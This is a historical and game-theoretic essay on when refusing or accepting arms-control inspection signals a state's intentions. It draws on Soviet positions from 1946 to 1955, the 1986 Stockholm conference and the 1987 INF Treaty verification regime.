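The first is that cheating must not pay. Say that a secret attempt to arm costs 0.1 and has a one-in-five chance of succeeding in any period. Success is worth 3 more than being caught and punished. The attempt is then worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.5. Against that, the cheat loses its reward, worth at most 1, if the weapons appear or if inspectors detect an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. If they detect such an attempt with probability τ, the expected penalty is 0.2 + 0.8τ. So τ must be at least 0.375. (The numbers are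 illustrative, and they leave out the discounting of future payoffs that the model includes.)

The second test is whether the monitoring state prefers keeping the agreement to using what its inspectors have learned. As access grows, inspectors detect more cheating, but they also see more that would help in a war. Suppose that once τ exceeds 0.3, they know enough that their government would do better by attacking. No level of access then passes both tests, and the two states arm although both would have preferred an agreement. The monitoring state can promise not to exploit its knowledge, but the promise is cheap talk, because a state that intended to attack could make it too.

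If inspection revealed nothing except compliance, the model would always allow an agreement, however tempting cheating was. Agreement is harder because inspectors also see whatever else is at the site. Checking that a country isn't producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, means visiting a few large reactors and enrichment plants. Checking that it isn't assembling bombs from material it already has could mean visiting many military bases, because the work is small in scale and resembles ordinary explosives testing. A country with a free press, whose relevant sites belong to civilian firms, also has less to reveal than one where the army owns the factories and the government conceals the condition of the economy.

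An outside body could in principle carry out the inspections and report only whether the host was complying. Coe and Vaynman see this as a possible way to avoid the trade-off, provided both sides trust the body to be impartial and to keep the other side's spies out.

The model is hard to reconcile with treating refusal as a confession. In it, a state without an agreement stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict. It can't be trying to hide that it is arming, since everybody already knows.

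### Why Moscow refused, 1946 to 1955

In June 1946 the United States presented the United Nations with the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear research under international control. The Soviet Union opposed it and proposed a ban on making and using nuclear weapons instead. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), who both worked in the Soviet foreign ministry, write in *Verification* that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to keep American superiority, since American bombs would stay intact while the controls were set up.

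They also acknowledge that Soviet diplomats wanted proposals that would let the country catch up in atomic research if Washington refused a complete ban. A Western observer who suspected that the Soviets had something to hide, or at least to protect, was therefore right. But this is weak evidence of intent, because with these payoffs a frightened security seeker facing a nuclear monopoly would also have wanted to catch up.

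At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each side would let the other photograph its territory from the air. Moscow refused, arguing that the photographs would show the United States where Soviet strategic sites were and help it aim its weapons. Kokeyev and Androsov explain that because the Americans had several times as many nuclear weapons, better aim could have enabled them to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike.

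This was a plausible reason, and the offer was also lopsided, since Eisenhower was asking Moscow to give up more than he was offering. The CIA's 1951 study had judged that the United States would gain relatively more collateral information from inspections because Soviet society was so closed, although it expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily on atomic research. By the reasoning of the game, American willingness and Soviet unwillingness were therefore both weak evidence of intent.

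Western governments mostly took Soviet objections to inspection as a sign of bad faith. Kokeyev and Androsov recall accusations that the Soviet Union was unwilling to accept thorough control, and suspicions that it meant to violate whatever it signed. Some American officials understood the objections better in private. A top-secret 1963 paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, listed target information as Moscow's main worry about inspection, followed by the presence on Soviet soil of an authority it didn't control.

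American offers were not always sincere either. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and give it the moral high ground. A state risks little by making an offer it expects to be refused, so the offer is not a credible signal of benign intent, and the refusal is almost worthless as evidence of the other side's intent.

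The roles were reversed in the 1920s. In 1926 the State Department instructed American negotiators that the United States would not tolerate inspection or observation by foreign bodies or individuals. In 1928 the Soviet Union, then much the weaker power, submitted a draft treaty that provided for on-site inspection wherever there was a well-founded suspicion of cheating. American officials thought inspections would reveal more about the United States than it would learn in return, and they worried in particular about what Japan might learn about the defences in the Philippines. An observer who treated every refusal of inspection as proof of bad intent would have had to conclude that the United States had bad intent too.

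There is reason to discount the Soviet explanation, because Kokeyev and Androsov were writing after their government had reversed its policy, and it suited them to present the old refusals as understandable at the time. Their account does allow a rough test, though. If Moscow refused inspection because it feared a stronger rival, its resistance should have faded once the two sides reached nuclear parity around 1970, but it mostly didn't. Kokeyev and Androsov call the continued refusals an anachronism and concede that they damaged trust in Soviet sincerity.

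They blame a bias against inspection that had hardened during the 1950s. Secrecy about the regime itself may also have played a part. The Soviet Union seems unlikely to have objected to all inspection on principle, because in 1959 it accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica, where it had few military secrets to lose. So the refusal of 1955 shows very little about Soviet intentions. The refusals of the 1970s are somewhat better evidence, though they could still have an innocent explanation.

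### When a refusal is evidence

There is a reasonable argument that refusing inspection suggests guilt. If several states each have a warehouse they can open without any burden, and rivals treat a state better the fewer weapons they find, a state with an empty warehouse will open it. The state with one weapon will then open too, because otherwise its rivals will group it with states that have dozens. The state with two will follow, and so on until only the state with the most weapons refuses, a process economists call unravelling. Under these conditions, refusing is close to admitting guilt.

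The argument assumes that opening a warehouse to inspectors does the state little harm, that rivals know this, and that a cleaner warehouse always brings better treatment. The first assumption fails because inspection exposes intelligence. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, show that the argument can fail even when inspection does almost no harm and inspectors never make mistakes, because a clean warehouse may bring worse treatment.

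In their game a small power decides whether to try to acquire advanced weapons and then whether to admit inspectors. A big power decides whether to attack. The big power may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks if it thinks the small power is unarmed. There is also a small chance that the small power has a leader who might pass weapons to terrorists.

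An unarmed small power doesn't want inspectors because they would show an opportunistic big power that it could attack safely. An armed one may not want them either, because the big power might take its openness for the boldness of a dangerous leader and attack to remove the threat. So neither has a reason to accept inspection first, and refusing doesn't reveal whether a small power is armed. Baliga and Sjöström find that there is always a stable outcome in which the small power never reveals whether it is armed, and another in which it always does.

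Doubt about whether a state is armed can even benefit both sides. If inspectors always revealed the truth, a weak state would have a strong reason to arm, since being found unarmed invites attack. If its rivals are unsure, the doubt gives it some protection, and it may forgo a costly weapons programme. But this holds only for some payoffs. When weapons are expensive enough, the weak state wouldn't arm even if inspectors could see everything, and the big power gains nothing by tolerating ambiguity. When the big power isn't much afraid of weapons in a dangerous leader's hands, armed states reveal themselves, and the only stable outcome is full disclosure.

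Saddam Hussein is the usual example. Baliga and Sjöström cite an account in which he told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove the doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Coe and Vaynman reject a related and more common explanation, that he was bluffing to deter Iran, citing research that found no evidence for it. They argue that he was protecting his own life. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved that office or similar sites, such as his palaces.

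Senior American officials took Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons. They were wrong about the weapons but less wrong about his intentions, because Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended. The obstruction was poor evidence of either, since a ruler in his position would have kept inspectors out of his palaces whether or not he had weapons or planned to build them.

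A refusal should lower trust less when a larger share of peaceful states would have refused the same demand. Suppose the judging state sees a one-third chance that the other state is peaceful, and every expansionist state would refuse. A refusal lowers that chance to about 5 percent if one peaceful state in ten would also refuse, but only to 20 percent if half of them would. The judging state therefore has to estimate how much the inspection would harm a peaceful state in the refuser's position, which depends on how many other secrets are at the site, how much stronger the inspecting side is, and whether that side has used inspectors as spies before.

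A government that can't make this estimate can change the demand and see whether the other state accepts. In the game, a security seeker that refuses an inspection because it faces a loss of 0.6 will accept if its rival redesigns the inspection to cut the loss to 0.4, while an expansionist will still refuse. A second refusal is then much stronger evidence than the first. Cutting the loss to 0.2 goes too far, because some expansionists will accept as well. In Iraq the United States kept demanding more access, by Coe and Vaynman's account, and each new refusal was as consistent with a ruler protecting himself as with one hiding weapons.

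## How the Soviet Union came to accept inspection at Stockholm in 1986

In September 1986 the Soviet government promised to let foreign inspectors into its territory within 36 hours of a request and gave up the right to refuse them. It had resisted Western demands for inspection since the 1940s. The promise was part of an agreement that the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania had spent more than two and a half years negotiating in Stockholm.

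The conference dealt with confidence-building measures, rules that make armies easier to watch so that governments are less likely to mistake an exercise for an attack or the reverse.

### Two years of deadlock

The conference opened on 17 January 1984, weeks after Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, a history that draws on British, French and American archives, describes the conference as the only East–West arms negotiation still running at the time.

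NATO governments wanted states to announce large exercises in advance, exchange information about their forces, invite observers and accept inspections. The Eastern governments wanted declarations, including a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and a treaty on the non-use of force. Neither would have shown benign intent, because a state planning a war could sign both and break them on the day it attacked. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called the demand for inspection "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence", as the Los Angeles Times recalled in *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*.

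NATO complained that the existing rules were too weak. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states were to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops, but on Soviet territory this applied only to a strip 250 kilometres deep. In September 1981, during the crisis in Poland, the Soviet army held an exercise with 100,000 troops without announcing it. When the United States protested, the Soviet Union replied that the exercise had taken place outside the strip. Robert Barry, the chief American negotiator at Stockholm, gave this account in written answers published in *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (1986), the record of a hearing before the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a US body that monitored the Helsinki agreements.

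Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and that summer he replaced Gromyko with Eduard Shevardnadze, who had no diplomatic experience. In September the American and Soviet ambassadors agreed on an outline for the final document. It included verification of announced exercises, but Moscow still hadn't agreed to inspectors.

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed that the world abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. Kosaka writes that the Soviet military had led the drafting and made the plan bold enough to please Gorbachev but unrealistic enough for the West to reject. Gorbachev took it more seriously than the military did, but Reagan told his advisers in February that the Soviets should be made to reveal that they weren't serious about reductions. His suspicion was reasonable, given that the drafters expected the West to reject the plan. In the same statement, Gorbachev made one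 small concession for Stockholm by dropping the demand that the agreement cover naval exercises.

Early in 1986, Gorbachev suggested that he might accept on-site inspection in arms control. But Soviet negotiators in Stockholm said this applied only to disarmament agreements and wasn't "appropriate" for confidence-building measures. *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) describes a gap in this period between Gorbachev's announcements and what Soviet diplomats did.

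Relations then got worse. The United States bombed Libya in April, and Moscow cancelled a meeting of foreign ministers in response. The British ambassador to the conference reported that most diplomats thought an agreement had at most a 50 percent chance.

### The Politburo meeting and the August offer

Gorbachev told a closed meeting of Soviet diplomats on 28 May that they had to learn quickly to turn ideas into concrete foreign policy actions. The speech was published in *У переломной черты* ("At the Turning Point") (Gorbachev 1986). On 26 June he invited Oleg Grinevsky, the ambassador to the Stockholm conference, to a meeting of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, which Kosaka calls highly unusual. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, opposed on-site inspection there, and Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky.

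Hotta credits the decision to Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky, who together overcame opposition from the military and the KGB. The KGB's role is harder to see in records from the time. The draft minutes of a Politburo meeting on 26 June, in the Bukovsky Archive's *Yakovlev on Congress of USSR Writers’ Union* (2016), list Gromyko and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, as attending, but not the KGB's chairman; the KGB may have made its case elsewhere.

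Kosaka's account of the argument inside the room also calls for some caution. He worked from Western archives, so the account probably comes from the memoir that Grinevsky later wrote with an American negotiator, and Grinevsky had reason to remember the argument as a victory. But Soviet policy did change within eight weeks, in the direction Grinevsky describes.

On 19 August, Grinevsky told the conference that the Soviet Union could agree to on-site inspections. He offered one or two mandatory inspections a year and said his government would have to accept them until the quota was used up. About ten days later, Akhromeyev came to Stockholm to confirm the offer. He addressed the conference in civilian clothes, then put on his uniform to answer questions from the press. The Los Angeles Times, in *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*, reported that he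 was the first chief of the Soviet General Staff to visit a Western country.

Akhromeyev offered to accept two inspections a year, in Soviet aircraft, with restricted military areas off limits. NATO asked for five a year, in aircraft from neutral countries.

### A concession that the Europeans had stopped counting on

Before the Soviet position changed, Britain and West Germany were preparing to compromise on inspection. British officials had drafted concessions by 17 June. On 25 June, the day before the Politburo met, the West Germans gave London their own draft, which offered stronger rules for observers instead of on-site inspection. The two governments merged the drafts, NATO endorsed the result by mid-July, and the British and West German ambassadors handed it to Grinevsky. Kosaka notes that the merged draft did not include inspection.

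This makes the concession look more generous than concessions made to secure an agreement usually are. An expansionist government that wanted the agreement only for better relations could have accepted the European package in July, kept its borders closed and gained most of the benefit. The Soviet government had that package for about a month before it publicly offered more.

But the Politburo had met before the package arrived, so Gorbachev probably decided in the belief that there would be no agreement without inspection. He had reason to keep believing this, because every participating state had to consent and in May the United States had blocked an agreement on human contacts at a meeting in Berne. Barry thought the veto made his threats to walk away from Stockholm more credible. Although the American, British, French and German ambassadors agreed on the compromise in principle on 7 July,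 the State Department was still calling inspection essential on 19 August. European governments were worried enough about another veto that the British foreign secretary raised it with Washington in September.

So the European package is only modest evidence that Moscow gave more than it had to. It is better evidence that British and German officials expected the Soviet Union to go on refusing. If a government does something its rivals thought no Soviet government would do, they should revise their view of its intentions or of how much the act hurts it. Barry's forecast supports revising the view of how much it hurts. In the spring, before any Soviet move, he predicted without assuming any change in Soviet intentions that the Soviets would eventually accept inspection, because they wanted an agreement and wanted the conference to continue.

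### What the document required

The Stockholm Document came into force on 1 January 1987. It was politically binding, so a government that broke it would lose credibility but would not violate a treaty. These were its main terms:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Advance notice | 42 days, for activities with at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, if organised as a division or at least two brigades or regiments |
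| Observers | The host must invite all other states at 17,000 troops or more |
| Very large exercises | Above 40,000 troops, only if announced by 15 November of the year before; above 75,000, only if announced a year earlier still |
| Grounds for inspection | Any state that doubts compliance can ask, and a dispute over its reasons can't delay the visit |
| Quota | A state need accept no more than three inspections a year, and no more than one from the same state |
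| Timing | The host replies within 24 hours and admits the team within 36 hours of the request; the inspection ends within 48 hours of the team's arrival in the area |
| Team | Up to four inspectors, who may split into two groups and bring their own maps, cameras and binoculars |
| Off limits | Sensitive points, defence installations, and the inside of ships, military vehicles and aircraft |

The rules covered Europe as far east as the Urals but not American or Canadian territory. The Soviet Union therefore accepted inspectors on its own soil, while the United States accepted them only among its forces in Europe.

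Hosts could have abused the list of exempt places by declaring a whole training ground sensitive. The document therefore required states to keep restricted areas as few and as small as possible, and prohibited them from using these areas to prevent the inspection of an exercise. A state's allies could also have used up the quota of three inspections it had to accept by making friendly visits. In an annexed statement, the conference's chairman recorded an understanding that states would not use their alliances to get around the quota.

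If a state ordered an exercise without warning its own troops, it did not have to give 42 days' notice and could wait to announce the exercise until it began. Barry explained that the West wanted this exception so that its armies could practise responding to a surprise attack.

The quota was a compromise. The Eastern governments wanted a limit on how many inspections each state had to receive, which favoured an alliance of seven members over one of sixteen. NATO wanted a limit on how many each state could request. The final agreement used the Eastern form, but required each state to accept up to three inspections a year instead of the one or two Grinevsky had offered.

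### The quarrel over aircraft

The disagreement over aircraft nearly outlasted the conference. The Soviet side insisted that inspectors fly in planes supplied and piloted by the inspected country, because it feared that foreign planes would be used for spying. NATO feared that the inspected country might supply defective planes to thwart an inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). NATO proposed using neutral aircraft with navigators from both sides.

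An honest host might have wanted to control the plane to limit the intelligence it gave away, and a cheating host to steer inspectors away from what it was hiding. NATO's proposal to use neutral aircraft was a sensible test, since it should have satisfied a host that worried only about spying by its rivals. The Soviet refusal therefore counts slightly against Moscow, though a neutral plane with a NATO navigator aboard might still have seemed risky to the General Staff.

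Eleven days before the deadline, Moscow recalled Grinevsky and his military adviser for consultations. On 17 September the *New York Times* reported that Washington was ready to accept Soviet aircraft. Barry later told the Commission that the leak hurt his position, but he probably wouldn't have won neutral aircraft anyway, because the other side was planning to let time run out. West German diplomats ended the quarrel with wording that aircraft would be "chosen by mutual agreement", which in practice let the host veto any plane but its own.

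Other clauses limited how a host could exploit its control of the plane. Inspectors chose the flight path, speed and altitude, and one of them could check the navigation instruments at any time. A pilot could still claim bad weather or engine trouble, but he couldn't easily fly inspectors over the wrong area.

The delegates stopped the conference clock on 19 September, the official deadline, and finished on the 22nd. An American team carried out the first inspection almost a year later, in late August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Until then the West had only a promise to rely on. Soviet and other Eastern governments had a poor record on such promises, and had invited observers to fewer than half of the exercises they announced under the Helsinki rules.

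### Why Moscow changed its mind

Barry attributed the result to Western pressure. He told the Commission that NATO had held together and that the Soviets had failed to divide the United States from its allies. He had an interest in saying so, but his explanation has some merit, because inspection was under negotiation only because the Americans had demanded it. The Soviet government also wanted things that only an agreement could bring. An American delegate told the *Los Angeles Times* that Moscow's main aim was a later conference on disarmament in Europe, which it knew it wouldn't get if Stockholm failed. Gorbachev saw a wider benefit too, telling the Politburo on 13 June that work in Europe also influenced the United States, according to notes in the Gorbachev Foundation's *Заседание Политбюро ЦК КПСС* (1986) ("Meeting of the Politburo").

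Pressure can't be the whole explanation, since NATO had been asking for inspection since January 1984 and the earlier leaders had refused. Gorbachev's arrival doesn't fully explain it either, because he had been in office for 15 months before the Politburo meeting. During that time, according to Hotta, Shevardnadze relied more on his officials' views than Gromyko had and gave negotiators more freedom, so a diplomat who knew that the talks would fail without inspection could get that message to the top.

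Hotta concludes that the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 was not the decisive impetus for the agreement, although it exposed the dangers of Soviet secrecy two months before the decision. The outline of September 1985 already included verification, seven months before the accident. Chernobyl did affect how Gorbachev talked. On 5 June, according to notes by his adviser Chernyaev (1986), he complained that every ministry treated its own site as private business, and said that the whole world was watching the leadership. He was talking about the clean-up, though, not about foreign inspectors. The accident may have weakened the defenders of secrecy inside the government, but that effect would be smaller and hard to measure.

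The most plausible account is that Western demands and the September deadline meant the Soviet Union could not get an agreement without accepting inspection, and that the new leadership in Moscow was willing to accept it when its predecessors had not been. If so, the acceptance was much stronger evidence about the intentions of Gorbachev and the people around him than about those of whoever might replace them.

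### How large a step it was

In Kydd's game, accepting the Stockholm rules would count as a small first step. They exposed the Soviet Union to at most three two-day inspections a year. An expansionist Soviet government would have lost some of its ability to threaten a neighbour with an unannounced exercise, as in 1981, and to hide preparations for an attack. It could still have broken the rules when it was ready. Asked what would stop the Soviets from violating the agreement and accepting the political consequences, Barry answered "Nothing", and explained that the agreement had only made those consequences worse.

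The later stakes were cuts in nuclear missiles, which the two superpowers agreed on the following year, and eventually cuts in the armies facing each other in Europe. Six days of inspection a year very likely mattered less than a tenth as much. Even if they mattered a tenth as much, making the first-step stakes 0.1, accepting inspection would have separated the two types under the payoffs used earlier only if Moscow's trust in the West was between about 4.5 and 5 percent. At any higher level of trust, some or all expansionists would have accepted inspection too.

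Accepting inspection could raise Western trust but could not by itself settle whether Soviet intentions were benign. If a Western government had initially seen a 20 percent chance that the Soviet Union was a security seeker, and thought that all security seekers and 60 percent of expansionists would accept these terms, it should have raised its estimate to 29 percent. If it thought that only 30 percent of expansionists would accept, it should have raised its estimate to 45 percent.

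Moscow also gave up little intelligence. The exemptions kept inspectors out of installations and vehicles, and Moscow refused to exchange detailed information about its forces or even to name the divisions that took part in exercises. The Los Angeles Times noted in *Europe Security Pact Approved* that the major intelligence services already knew most of what NATO had wanted from that exchange. Inspection was more useful to countries without satellites, and Barry described it as the only means of verification open to all 35 states. For Washington, Moscow's consent was weak evidence of intent, because it mostly allowed a closer look at things American satellites could already see.

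Marshal Akhromeyev's losing fight against inspection is better evidence that Gorbachev was sincere. If Gorbachev had planned to cheat, he could have told the General Staff privately that the inspectors would be sent away when the time came, and Akhromeyev would have had less to fight about. Akhromeyev might have objected to foreign officers on Soviet soil even as part of a deception, so his opposition doesn't prove that Gorbachev was sincere, but it is what we would expect from a sincere decision.

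Western governments could not see the Politburo's argument in June 1986. They saw Gromyko publicly refuse inspection in 1984, the head of the Soviet armed forces announce a policy that his own institution had long resisted, and the negotiators hurriedly recalled in September 1986. The military chief's appearance also made it more awkward for the General Staff to obstruct the inspections later. But a staged concession could have looked much the same from Stockholm, and outsiders had no good reason to think this one was genuine until accounts of the Politburo meeting emerged later.

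## The INF Treaty of 1987 and where the United States drew back

In December 1987, less than fifteen months after the Stockholm conference, Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It opened 130 missile sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia to American inspectors, and allowed some inspectors to live beside a Soviet missile factory for up to 13 years. It also obliged the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In the spring of 1987 the United States had asked for even wider inspection, but it withdrew much of the request in August, when Moscow seemed ready to accept it.

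### Unequal cuts

The two governments agreed to give up every ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, in Asia as well as in Europe. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, gives the numbers they destroyed:

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (above 1,000 km) | 889 | 677 |
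| Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The treaty was less one-sided than the totals suggest. The Soviet missiles mainly threatened America's allies, while the American missiles in Western Europe could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Gorbachev called one of them, the Pershing II, "a gun pressed to our temple", as Savranskaya and Blanton report in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. American specialists doubted that the Pershing II had the range or accuracy for the attack Moscow feared, but the Soviet military believed the danger was real and supported the treaty for that reason, though it objected to including the shorter-range missiles.

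### How the inspections worked

The system began with an exchange of lists. The treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) required each government to declare all its missiles and launchers as of 1 November 1987, give their locations, and update the list every six months. The missiles and launchers had to stay at the listed sites or be in transit between them for no more than 25 days, so a single missile anywhere else would prove a violation.

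American intelligence could not have checked the Soviet list from above, because satellites could count missile shelters but not see inside them. In 1986 the Joint Chiefs of Staff admitted that they could not locate 36 launchers for the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads. *The Verification Issue*, which Dewey (1987) published for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, explains why the starting count matters. If Moscow had 800 launchers but let the Americans believe it had 440, halving the force would leave it with 400 launchers instead of 220.

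The treaty provided for five kinds of inspection:

| Inspection | Where and when | What inspectors checked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Listed sites, in the first 60 days of inspections | That the declared numbers were right |
| Elimination | Destruction sites, until 1991 | That the host really destroyed the missiles |
| Close-out | Listed sites, after the host had closed them | That no missiles or missile work remained |
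| Short-notice | Sites that had been on the list, until 2001 | That nothing had come back |
| Permanent monitoring | The gates of one plant in each country, for 3 to 13 years | That no banned missile left the plant |

In the 60 days from 1 July 1988, American teams carried out 114 baseline inspections and Soviet teams 31. One team from each country also measured the other country's missiles, so that later inspectors could recognise a banned missile by its dimensions. This account comes from the inspectors' own history, part of which the Federation of American Scientists has put online.

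For a short-notice inspection, a team flew to an agreed airport and named the site only after landing. The host then had nine hours to take the team to the site, where it could stay for 24 hours. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the yearly quotas for these inspections as 20 for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. That allowed a maximum of 185 over 13 years.

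The permanent monitors worked at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and at a former Pershing II rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Each side could post up to 30 people to watch the gates and patrol the perimeter day and night. The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a slightly larger intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. According to The Moscow Times (2012), the inspectors had to make sure no SS-20 left the plant inside an SS-25. They planned to scan every railcar that carried a missile out, but the scanner arrived late. Senator Jesse Helms, an opponent of the treaty, used the delay to argue that nobody could verify it, according to The Moscow Times (2015).

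Each host could limit what the other side's inspectors learned. National escorts accompanied every visit, the monitors stayed outside the production areas, and each government could reject people the other proposed to post at a plant. Inspectors could not visit research and development launch sites. The United States also expected spying. When it set up the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, the director of the FBI chose one of the agency's three deputy directors, who dealt only with counterintelligence.

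The agency's official history, Joseph Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), reports that planners expected the work to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. By May 1991 the Americans had made more than 400 inspections and the Soviets more than 230. By contrast, all the Stockholm states together made five challenge inspections in 1987.

The inspections ended in 2001. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

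### What the Soviet leaders decided

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to remove these missiles from Europe, but only as part of a package that also covered long-range weapons and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme. The Americans wanted a separate agreement on them.

On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies in the party leadership, sent him a long memorandum in favour of "untying the package". His argument was mostly about American politics. The scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, and right-wingers dominated his administration, so Moscow needed a striking initiative if it wanted any agreement before Reagan left office. Yakovlev also pointed out that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing, which would hurt its image in Europe unless something distracted attention.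 He implied that the necessary concessions would not damage Soviet security. The Politburo agreed the next day, with the support of everyone who spoke, including the defence minister, Sokolov.

An adviser to an expansionist leader could have written most of this memorandum, since it recommends the concession because the Soviet Union could make it without serious loss and the timing was good. It had also become easier for Moscow to separate an INF agreement from its demand for limits on SDI. Savranskaya and Blanton report that Soviet scientists had questioned whether SDI was technically feasible, and that Gorbachev's fear of it had faded by early 1987. He therefore gave up less than American officials may have supposed when he dropped that demand.

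The next concession was harder for the military to accept. In April Secretary of State George Shultz pressed for the treaty to cover the SS-23, or Oka, a new mobile missile that the Soviet Union had tested only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. Shevardnadze agreed in principle on 13 April and Gorbachev confirmed it the next day. Marshal Akhromeyev, who normally attended such talks, was invited to join only after the decision had been made, so press reports made it look as if he had approved the concession.

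Sokolov called the concession a "state crime". In late May a West German amateur pilot flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov and remove other senior officers. Those who kept criticising the concession at party meetings faced threats of party discipline. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed all 239 of its Okas.

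The military's complaint about procedure was reasonable, but its complaint about the missile was weaker. Papers for a meeting of senior Soviet officials in October put the Oka's actual range at up to 600 kilometres in a modified version, and included advice not to tell the Americans. Shultz's demand was therefore better founded than it looked, and the concession smaller than it looked. The advice also shows that parts of the Soviet government still preferred concealment two months before Gorbachev signed a treaty based on exchanging data.

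On 9 July Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would destroy its missiles in Asia too, instead of keeping the 100 warheads he and Reagan had discussed at Reykjavik. He admitted that the cuts would be disproportionate, but said clearing Europe of nuclear weapons justified them. When he made the offer public later that month, American officials welcomed it but wondered what he would ask for in return, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Questions remain*.

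### Washington asks to go almost anywhere

The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* described the verification plan that American negotiators presented in Geneva on 12 March 1987 as probably the most sweeping in the history of arms control. Each side would station about 200 people at six to 14 of the other's missile facilities. Each could also visit any other suspected site at short notice, and the host could not refuse.

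An official conceded that the Soviets could in principle demand to see CIA headquarters. He said the Americans would then demand to see KGB headquarters, and he expected both sides to show restraint. Few officials thought Moscow would accept the whole plan.

In February 1986 a Soviet general offered to destroy the SS-20s in Europe in front of international inspectors if NATO matched the move, the Los Angeles Times reported at the time. Gorbachev reportedly told American visitors that they would find him "more demanding than you are" on verification. Shultz remarked that March that "it's easy to talk about verification," but that it was a different matter when it came home to roost. Both quotations appear in the newspaper's *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S* (1987).

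In late March Moscow announced verification proposals that went further than the American ones. These extended an American demand, since the American plan already contained short-notice visits without a right of refusal, though Savranskaya and Blanton credit Moscow with introducing the principle of inspection "anytime anywhere". Gorbachev repeated the offer to Shultz in person on 14 April. By August Shevardnadze was proposing very strict inspection of chemical-weapons installations as well as missile sites and factories.

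### The American retreat

On 25 August the Americans gave Soviet negotiators a much narrower plan. It dropped the permanent inspectors at missile plants and limited short-notice visits to a small number of declared facilities. *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*, a Washington Post story that the Los Angeles Times carried that day, gave opposition from intelligence agencies and allies as the main reason. Officials and other critics had raised several objections:

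- **Intelligence sites.** The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy wanted no challenge inspections where Soviet visitors might see equipment for gathering intelligence or learn about nuclear weapons technology.
- **Allied bases.** Britain and West Germany didn't want Soviet inspectors searching for American missiles near their own sensitive bases.
- **Contractors' secrets.** Private companies made American missiles, and a Pentagon official told Time magazine that the thought of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta plant "drove our people up the wall".
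- **Constitutional limits.** The Fourth Amendment protects private property against unreasonable searches, and Dewey mentions fears that inspection would violate it. Senator Dale Bumpers thought Congress would have to pass a new law before Soviet inspectors could enter private plants, though Pentagon officials doubted this.

The State Department denied that it had softened its position. Its spokeswoman, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, said that a complete ban was easier to police than a limit of 100 warheads because the missile plants would have to be dismantled. Her point about the plants was reasonable, since inspectors enforcing a limit would have had to count each factory's output, while any new missile would violate a ban.

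The global ban explains the rest of the retreat less well, because a state could still cheat by hiding missiles at an undeclared site, which the right to inspect anywhere had been meant to prevent. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said the same day that the United States had to stop Moscow from using inspections to acquire American technology unrelated to the treaty. The officials who blamed the intelligence agencies were probably closer to the truth, although they too gave the ban as a secondary reason.

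The Americans soon found that they had dropped too many of their inspection demands. The SS-20 and the SS-25 had nearly the same lower stage and looked alike to satellites, so the United States could not verify a ban on the SS-20 while the Votkinsk plant shipped SS-25s without inspection. In the autumn the Americans asked again for inspectors at the plant. Moscow replied by asking to inspect American plants that made cruise missiles, and held out on Votkinsk until the last minutes of the negotiations on 24 November. "They thought we were just bluffing," a senior American official said in the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987).

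### Why the demand was weak evidence

The Soviet negotiators had some reason to suspect a bluff. Time reported that some hard-liners in Washington had wanted strict inspection because they expected it to make Moscow reject the treaty. The National Security Archive (2016) cites a similar account of the ban itself from Gorbachev's spokesman, Andrei Grachev. He said the drafters of Reagan's "zero option" of 1981, the original proposal to scrap all these missiles, expected a refusal, as did the drafters of Gorbachev's abolition plan.

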